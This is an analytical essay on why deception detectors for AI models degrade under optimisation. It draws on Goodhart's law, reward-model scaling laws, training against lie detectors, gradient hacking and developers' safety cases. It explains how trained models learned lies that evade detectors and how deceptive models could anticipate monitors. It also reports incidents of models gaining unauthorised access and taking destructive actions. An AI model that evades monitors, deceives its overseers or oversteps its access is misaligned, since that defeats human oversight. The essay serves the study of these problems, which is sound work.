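Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. If the true value and the error are independent and both follow bell curves with the same spread, a candidate who scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. High scores therefore overstate the true value, but candidates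 with higher scores are still better on average.

In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship doesn't hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Haralambiev's belief probe may have had this problem with the Mistral fanatic, which scored far outside the range used for calibration. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

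Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, without teaching the pupils anything. Similarly, moving a signal to where a probe can't detect it changes the probe's reading without changing what the probe is meant to measure.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the payment. The agent doesn't need to tamper with the measure. Suppose a detector's score is a model's true honesty plus an error, and a model pursues its own goal only where it expects the error to raise its score. Developers who keep the highest-scoring models will then tend to keep models that are pursuing their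 own goals.

Using the measure to choose among finished models that aren't trying to pass creates only the regressional and extremal problems. Training on the measure adds the causal problem, and a deceptive model that understands the measure adds the adversarial problem.

### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a proxy before it stops helping. Their proxies were reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and trained smaller proxies on its labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score that the large reward model gave its answers, which they call the gold score.

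They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it follows

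R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's own score can keep rising. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak gold score at d = α/2β for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

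In best-of-n, divergence grows very slowly with n, the number of answers ranked by the proxy, because the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers and falls back to its starting value at about 200 billion. The gold score peaks at a larger divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, but developers can reach very large divergences just by continuing to train.

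Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. More training data for the proxy gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Penalising the model for moving away from the original had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The constants in these studies don't carry over to a deception detector because it measures something else, but the pattern of gold scores rising and then falling might.

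Whether the true value eventually collapses depends largely on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under, say, a bell curve. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed error, a model can get as high a proxy score as you like while staying very close to the original model and being no better than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original model can raise the true value without limit.

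Similar results have been proven for selection, where developers accept any model that scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold can make the accepted models worse. Suppose model quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model's score equals its quality, except that one model in a thousand, at random, gets 100 extra points by mistake. With a threshold of 2, the accepted models have an average quality of about 2.3. With a threshold of 10, almost all the accepted models are ones that got the extra points, and their average quality is about 0.

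| Score needed to pass | Passing models that got the extra points | Average true quality of passing models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.0015 |

An error with a maximum size isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect at these thresholds. If a detector has a rare blind spot of this sort, developers who have doubts and demand an even cleaner reading will mostly select models in the blind spot.

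The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is encouraging. However, their positive results require errors to be independent of the true value, and they think real errors probably aren't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence. Nobody knows which kind of tail a deception detector's errors have, and rare errors are hard to find in a small test.

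*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain from optimising against a proxy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

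Confirmed examples of strategic deception are much scarcer than preference comparisons, so a detector trained on them could probably withstand very little optimisation against it. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and doesn't account for a model that is trying to fool the proxy.

### Discarding a model or training it again

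In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) argues that developers should use a detector to reject models and never to train them. In his example, nine out of ten training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change in weights could turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes.

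If the developers penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects a passing model to be aligned only about 10% of the time, because training will turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If they save the test until the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned.

He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The next passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

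The same contrast appears with the earlier figures of a 10% prior, a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 models, the detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9 of the other 900. The table compares what happens if developers discard the flagged models and rerun training independently with what happens if they train every flagged model until it passes.

| What happens to the flagged models | Deceptive models among those that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
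|---|---|---|
| Developers discard them | 5 of 896 | 0.56% |
| Training removes the deception from all 95 | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Training removes it from half and hides it in the rest | 52.5 of 1,000 | 5.25% |
| Training hides it in all 95 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

Training helps somewhat in the third case because it nearly halves the number of deceptive models. But every model now passes, so passing no longer helps identify which models are deceptive. Developers who still relied on the original miss rate would estimate a 0.56% chance that a passing model is deceptive, when the actual chance is more than nine times higher. Training would do as well as discarding only if it hid the deception in at most about one in 160 of the flagged deceptive models.

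Discarding flagged models can be expensive. With these figures, about nine runs in ten pass, so the developers rarely need a second. In MacDermott's example only 18% pass, so they would need five or six runs on average. A reply to his post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, gives a hypothetical in which each run costs $10 billion. At that price, getting a model that passes would cost about $56 billion on average, and a company might well deploy a flagged model, or train it until it passed, long before spending that much.

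The 0.56% figure also depends on each new run being an independent draw. One commenter objected that either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that everything the developers try produces a deceptive model and a 90% chance that nothing does. If the first run passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still 0.56%. If the detector flags the first run and passes the second, the chance that the second is deceptive is 35%. After two flagged runs and a pass, it is 98%, because two false alarms in a row are so unlikely.

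Developers who kept rerunning training until a model passed would always get one eventually, but it would have a 10% chance of being deceptive, the same as if they had never tested. They therefore have to treat each failure as evidence about their whole approach, as well as about the model they discard.

Independence also fails when developers adjust their training after each failure. They might change the data and keep the changes that improve the detector's score. This amounts to training on the detector slowly and by hand, and hiding deception improves the score just as removing it does. If the adjustments left the share of deceptive models at 10% but raised the detector's miss rate from 5% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is deceptive would be 5.3%.

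MacDermott accepts that real developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. He points out that in ordinary machine learning, fitting a model too closely to the data held back for checking is a much smaller problem than fitting it too closely to the training data. That is a fair reason to prefer discarding, but it doesn't justify using the 0.56% figure after twenty rounds of adjustment. It would be safer for developers to set the number of attempts in advance and choose each new method for reasons unrelated to the detector's score.

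The reply to MacDermott argues that training on a detector can still be the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes the test equal the odds before the test times a factor that reflects how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models. Training on the test usually reduces that factor, but it can also improve the odds before the test. If a penalty early in training cut the share of deceptive models from 10% to 0.3%, a passing model would have a 0.3% chance of being deceptive even if the detector had become useless, which is still lower than 0.56%.

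This benefit is most likely early on, when the model's values are still forming and it isn't yet capable enough to fake the result. Later, the same pressure may only teach it to fake the result. Hubinger's plan of steering a model away from precursors relies on this early period. The plan's weakness is that the developers would need evidence for the 0.3% from something other than the detector they had trained on.

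### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector is used to help decide which answers to reward in training. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model has background information and a user asks about it. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it.

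A detector trained on activations from 5% of the examples helped label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The scores represent human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

A model that lied without regard to the detector would gain from lying only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. If the detector catches a share t, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which exceeds the 1 point for an honest answer only when t is below 1/3. In the experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, because training led them to the particular lies that the detector missed.

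The outcome depended heavily on the detector and the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. A model trained with DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, without writing any of its own during training.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
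|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | about 80% | 15% |

Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at every realistic level of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these models have little chance to learn which lies get past the detector. But DPO usually trains models less well than methods that let them explore.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model also affected how much the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty helped because the starting model had already been trained to be honest. If the starting model were deceptively aligned, the penalty would preserve the deception.

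The experiment also shows that a miss rate can be badly misleading after training. The detector in the table's second row missed 43% of lies in the original examples but nearly all the lies of the model trained with it. Many of those lies still scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though it would also have caused more false alarms. Developers who looked only at the detector's verdicts would have missed the warning sign in this gap between scores.

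Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in training only when the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method explores little, a strong penalty discourages the model from moving away from an honest one, and a separate monitor is kept out of training. They don't know whether these conditions would be enough for much larger models, which might learn to evade a detector from fewer examples.

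The test was easier in one respect than real training on internal signals would be. The detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so training could change only the wording of the answers and could not shift a signal from x to y. The lies also directly contradicted information in the prompt, whereas a deceptively aligned model might get through training without lying.

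### The dispute over training on internal signals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on such signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) collects the arguments. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of current alignment methods, wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He would let developers train on a model's output but never on the tools that reveal how the model produced it, because developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour. Studies, including one by OpenAI, have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to misbehave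 without triggering it. OpenAI has said it hides the chain of thought from its automated graders.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers already use proxies based on a model's behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid proxies based on its internals. Some requirements may be much easier to state in terms of internals, such as that the model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. That requirement would be exactly the right one for preventing deceptive alignment. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has also defended training on internals, though he calls the defence "highly contingent" in the title of his post.

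Nanda is right that behaviour and internals are both proxies, but that can be a reason not to train on either. John Wentworth objects to training on behaviour too, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to detect. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the result with internal measures, while those who train on both may have no independent check left.

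For that reason, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends, as a best guess, training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation. The plan's success depends on whether training against one detector also weakens the others.

In the earlier example, 52.5 of the 1,000 models were still deceptive after all the flagged ones had been trained to pass detector A. The developers could then discard any model that a second detector, B, flags. If B has the same error rates as A, and training against A hasn't changed them, the chance that a passing model is deceptive falls from 5.25% to 0.28%. If B misses half of the models in which training hid the deception from A, the chance is 2.5%. If the developers had used both detectors only to discard models, rather than to train them, the chance would be about 0.03%, provided the detectors' errors were independent.

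Researchers could measure this effect by training AuditBench's models against one detection method and checking how much worse the other methods became at finding any remaining bad behaviour. In one hopeful result from 2026, a newly trained probe could still detect dishonesty in small models after they were trained against an internal detector. But developers need labelled examples of deception to train a new probe, and they have few they can trust for strategic deception. They also can't keep adjusting the training until the model passes B too, since that would make B another training signal.

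Some safety organisations take a middle position. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that developers could study ways of removing misalignment by iterating against their detectors, or even training against them, and that this would be more useful with more robust detectors. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) argues that detectors able to withstand optimisation could help produce aligned models as well as catch misaligned ones, but concedes that "the research is not there yet".

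The case for training on internal signals is strongest early in training, when the model isn't yet deceptive and developers have a separate way to check the result. It is weakest when a detector has flagged a finished model and training is an easy way to clear the flag.

### Gradient descent and the deceptive model as adversaries

In all these experiments, the pressure on the detector came from training. A deceptively aligned model could also try to pass on purpose. Hubinger considers the model a harder adversary than gradient descent, because the model can plan around the tools while gradient descent only takes small steps.

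Gradient descent can exploit a detector only if the detector's output affects training, either directly or through the developers' choices. A deceptive model doesn't need this feedback, because it can work out what a detector probably looks for. Hubinger thinks people might even learn to fool a lie detector this way, without practising on one. Developers might manage to keep details of their own tools out of the training data, but it would be very hard to hide from a large language model that such tools exist.

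Keeping a detector out of training therefore prevents gradient descent from teaching a model to evade it, but a model that anticipates the test can still do so. The 0.56% figure for discarding models that fail assumes that deceptive models pass 5% of the time. If models that anticipate the test pass half the time, the figure rises to 5.3%, even without any training on the detector.

As Hubinger concedes, gradient descent still has the advantages of direct access to the weights and more computation. According to the reply to MacDermott, gradient descent might defeat a detector that the finished model couldn't defeat by reasoning, but this is unlikely if the model is very smart. The comparison with people is also uncertain. Researchers can read a model's activations much more easily than a person's neurons, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does, for example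 by choosing what to write in a database that it consults later.

The two adversaries may also work together. In gradient hacking, a model deliberately influences how gradient descent changes it. Hubinger compares this to eating candy to reward yourself for doing your homework. In reinforcement learning, a model can crudely influence these changes by avoiding certain actions, but protecting a chosen part of itself from gradient descent would take much finer control.

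A deceptive model could benefit from training on a detector even without that control. If it approached its problems in many different ways, some would happen to trigger the detector less than others, and training would reinforce those even if the model didn't know which of its thoughts the detector could pick up. Studying each training step might not reveal the problem, since every step would look like ordinary learning from a reward. A measure used to train such a model would have to withstand both the model and the training process at once, which is what Hubinger's eighth and hardest level requires.

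## What an insufficient measure can still support

No known measure stays reliable both when a model is deceptive and when the model is trained on the measure's results, but developers still have to decide which models to train, use and release. A weaker measure can provide useful evidence for those decisions. Its usefulness depends on what the developers want to conclude and whether their other evidence fails in the same cases.

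### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries made such arguments long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system poses no unacceptable risk. The stated use matters because a good argument for letting a model summarise documents offline gives little support for letting it rewrite its developer's training code.

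Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how such an argument could deal with scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Their definition is broader than deceptive alignment because it includes models that start scheming only after training. They split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

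A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model can't reason well enough about its situation. They can argue that the third is small because the model is too weak to do serious harm, or because monitoring and other controls would stop it. Balesni and colleagues treated these as the core arguments. They gave arguments about the second factor, alignment, only a supporting role because they thought the science behind them was "too nascent".

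Evidence from inside the model can still help with the second factor. Balesni and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, might reveal whether a model is trying to distinguish staged opportunities to misbehave from real ones. Researchers might also learn which properties of models or training have led to scheming before, and show that a new model lacks them. This is close to Hubinger's idea of checking for precursors. A probe can also help with the third factor by raising an alarm while the model is running.

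An insufficient measure can still be well worth having. Suppose a model is certainly capable of scheming, there is a 10% chance that it will, and the developers' controls fail against 5% of scheming models. The risk that the model schemes and the controls fail is then 0.5%. If the model passes a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that it will scheme falls to 0.56% and the overall risk to 0.028%. Even a detector that misses half of all scheming models, with the same false-alarm rate, would reduce the overall risk to about 0.27%.

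This calculation assumes that the controls work as well against schemers that pass the detector as against other schemers. But the ones that pass may be the most skilled. If they beat the controls half the time, the risk with the better detector is 0.28%, ten times the first estimate. Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers developers put into the formula today would very likely be miscalibrated. The formula is more useful for finding the assumptions an argument depends on.

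### Three different claims

After examining a model, a developer might claim that it found no sign of deception, that deception is unlikely, or that it has ruled deception out. People easily move from one claim to the next, although each requires more evidence than the one before.

The first claim, that a search found nothing, can be true however bad the search was. Suppose a detector misses 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a model with a 10% prior probability of being deceptive passes, the developer can honestly report finding nothing, but the probability that the model is deceptive has fallen only to 9.2%.

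A developer who claims that deception is unlikely must also defend a prior and a miss rate. The claim can be true without any search, since someone who shares Wheaton's prior of under 1% already thinks deception unlikely. Ruling deception out requires evidence that its probability is below a stated bound, but researchers don't have enough confirmed cases to show that any detector's miss rate is low enough.

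A report of finding nothing also depends on where the developer looked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped to find the transcripts had missed a set of them. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect detector would have missed that incident in the original scan, because the scan did not include those transcripts.

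### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of deceptive models, and developers reject any model that either detector flags. If the misses are independent, 5% of 5% of deceptive models pass, or 0.25%. But if the second detector misses half of the deceptive models that the first one misses, 2.5% pass. With a 10% prior probability that a model is deceptive and a 1% false-alarm rate for each detector, the probability that a passing model is deceptive is about 0.03% in the first case and 0.28% in the second.

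Testing the detectors separately can't distinguish these cases, because each detector's own miss rate is 5% in both. Researchers have to run both detectors on the same deceptive models and count how many of the first detector's misses the second also misses. Out of 1,000 deceptive models, the first detector would miss about 50. The second would miss two or three of those if the misses were independent, and about 25 if it missed half. With only 60 deceptive models, the first detector would miss about three, far too few to show how the second performs on the models the first misses.

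Developers can't tell from a combined miss rate of 2.5% whether a third detector would help. One possible explanation for that rate is that a tenth of deceptive models are skilled at hiding. Each detector catches all the unskilled ones and misses half of the skilled ones, independently of the other detector. A quarter of the skilled models then get past both detectors, which is 2.5% of all deceptive models. Another possible explanation is a blind spot, in which about 2.4% of deceptive models work in a way that no detector of this type can read, while misses among the rest are independent. The table shows what happens as developers add detectors that each miss 5%.

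| Number of detectors | Independent misses | Skilled minority | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01% | 2.4% |

Each extra detector halves the miss rate if the misses come from a skilled minority of deceptive models, but adding more than two helps very little if the detectors share a blind spot. Each one also adds false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, ten detectors that each flag 1% of harmless models would together flag nearly 10% of them. Developers would do better to look for a different type of detector. If it caught every model the first one missed, the combined miss rate would be zero, even if the new detector missed 5% of deceptive models overall.

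Detectors can miss the same cases because researchers developed them on the same kind of example. Cooney and colleagues tested a linear probe and a classifier that uses unrelated questions. The two work in very different ways, but both did well on lies the model was instructed to tell and fell to about chance on lies it was trained to tell. A developer who had seen only the results on instructed lies might have expected each detector to catch what the other missed.

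Detectors can also share inputs. If a model reconsiders its good behaviour only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a probe, a monitor of its written reasoning and a behavioural test can all miss the deception because none of them is run on that input. A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem for every method that relies on tests. When developers use AI systems to judge transcripts, judges built from closely related models may make the same mistakes, especially if they are also related to the model under examination. Training can later cause more shared failures, if a model trained to get past one detector also becomes harder for the others to read.

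Measures work best in combination when they would fail for different reasons. For example, a lie detector that examines the finished model pairs well with a check for long-range planning in copies saved early in training, because a model that has learned to fool lie detectors can't change those earlier copies. Two lie detectors trained on the same transcripts make a much weaker pair, even if each scores higher than the check on the early copies.

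### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic publishes the most detailed arguments of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and METR reviewed the report independently.

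By August 2026, the argument had grown to eight main claims. The one closest to deceptive alignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This would include a model with a hidden goal active in every setting. Anthropic therefore claims that such deception is very unlikely, without claiming to have ruled it out. The February report had included the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which sounds much more absolute. The August wording is better because it leaves open the possibility that something was missed.

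Anthropic gives four grounds for the August claim. It considers this kind of misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its experience with adversarially designed training, and unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment. It also thinks the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment.

None of these grounds is rated as strongly as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends heavily on how they combine. Suppose each of the four cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of four. If they are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 256, which takes a 10% prior to about 0.04%. If they all rest on a single assumption, together they might cut the odds only by a factor of four, which takes the same prior to 2.7%. The grounds seem to overlap. Earlier models are reassuring only if they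 were aligned, and Anthropic has presumably judged that partly from earlier assessments. If a deceptive model can pass such an assessment, past and present results could both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic's argument relies more on alignment than the sketch by Balesni and colleagues, where alignment played a supporting role. Anthropic does argue that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic thinks its controls are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting catastrophe, so its conclusion that overall risk is low depends heavily on the claim that the misalignment isn't there.

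The claims made for individual models are shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its public account of the model's testing, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", meaning that Anthropic found no sign of a new problem. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and refers to the August report for its reasons. Because this judgment is about harm, it could be true of a deceptive model if controls prevented the model from causing such harm.

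The main alignment result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) comes from an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, on which Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. The result is good evidence that the model is less likely to take reckless actions, but a deceptively aligned model that recognised the simulations would also have scored well.

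The outside testing is not a check on this claim either. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release to judge how much the model could speed up AI research, and states that it did not try, in its summary, to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

Internal evidence has contributed more to Anthropic's understanding of misbehaviour it could already see. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. A transcript might not have shown whether the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The analyses indicate that it hadn't, so developers have less reason to expect clearer instructions to solve the problem.

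Internal tools can also show that a behavioural result is too reassuring. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* summarises Anthropic's finding that the model behaved deceptively more often when researchers suppressed its internal awareness of being tested. If this is right, some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. In both examples, the internal evidence counted against the model and was convincing because researchers had found something specific. They did not use either method to show that there was nothing else to find.

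Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", where Anthropic considers whether training might have spoiled its evidence.

So far, events outside the assessments have changed Anthropic's risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents show that the previous rating allowed too little for what Anthropic didn't know, though they don't show that any model was deceptively aligned.

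Neither word comes with a number, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the risk changed. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in November that the risk from the newer Mythos 5.2 was still low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) described Anthropic's rating process as collecting a lot of data, "and then we vibe". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was moderately positive about the August report, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst of what it knew. Readers of any safety case written by a developer have to assume something similar.

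### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI's stated argument relies less on alignment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. The paper makes none of the three claims about deception and mostly addresses the third factor in the formula, the chance of serious harm if a model misbehaves.

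Internal evidence contributes to this argument through monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it produces. When a classifier flags something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. In August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its Astra model.

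Unlike two detectors that can each raise the alarm, a chain like this catches a dangerous action only if both stages flag it. Suppose the classifiers miss 5% of dangerous actions and the investigators wrongly dismiss 5% of the dangerous ones they receive. The chain catches 95% of 95%, so it misses 9.75%, nearly twice as many as the classifiers alone. But it also raises far fewer false alarms. If each stage independently flags 1% of harmless actions, the chain flags one in 10,000. This makes a chain a sensible choice for a system that has to check every token, but the investigators can't catch anything the classifiers miss.

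These monitors also look for dangerous actions, which is easier than looking for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model that was waiting for a better opportunity would take no dangerous action for them to detect. If the monitors stopped it when it finally acted, they would prevent the harm even though no one had known about its goal.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes what the company wants to be able to argue. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. In them, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests, set limits beyond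 which training can't continue, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. These recommendations protect evidence that a later safety case would need, but they don't provide an argument that a particular model isn't deceptive.

### How reliable a measure can become

Developers could rely much more on internal evidence if the tools became good enough. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the tools can and must reach that level. A model that hides its intentions will look fine from the outside, so behavioural evidence is weakest where the danger is greatest. Amodei thought extremely capable AI might arrive within a couple of years, and he considered it unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such systems work. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems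 through interpretability by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like a medical scan that developers could use to diagnose a model, and use again after treating it.

Catching 90% of deceptive models is an ambitious goal, but meeting it wouldn't necessarily rule out deception. If a model had a 10% chance of being deceptive before the scan and the tool had a 1% false-alarm rate, a model that passed would still have a 1.1% chance of being deceptive. Repeated scans would also lose much of their value if developers kept adjusting the treatment until the scan was clean.

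Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubted that current research would produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether from the inside or the outside. The tools give an imperfect picture of a model, so failing to find deception with them doesn't show that there is none. But Nanda still thought interpretability was worthwhile. Behavioural methods have serious weaknesses too, and internal tools can add a layer of monitoring, help explain strange behaviour and test whether a model acts differently when it thinks it isn't being observed. He would make interpretability part of a portfolio of defences, each of which makes a disaster somewhat less likely.

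Hubinger demands that developers show they understand a model. A portfolio of individually weak evidence wouldn't meet that standard just by being large. Once models can hide deception well, developers should expect to find no sign of it whether it is there or not.

All three want more interpretability research, and none of them thinks that existing tools can rule out deception in a model that is good at hiding it. Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable the tools are likely to become in time, which research could settle. Nanda and Hubinger disagree mainly about what developers can do if the tools remain unreliable. The answer depends on whether the layers of Nanda's portfolio fail independently. If they do, the portfolio can become very reliable even though no single layer is. If a model that can fool one layer can usually fool the rest, the portfolio has the same weakness as its layers,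 and Hubinger is right to ask for something else.

Nanda's case is stronger for today's models, which often leave evidence in their reasoning, actions and activations. Hubinger's gets stronger as models become more capable, because general skill at hiding is one of the most likely reasons for several detectors to miss the same deception. Developers could test this by measuring how often a second detector misses what the first one missed, using model organisms of increasing ability. If that share rose with ability, it would be a sign that the detectors were becoming less independent, even if each one's own miss rate hadn't changed.

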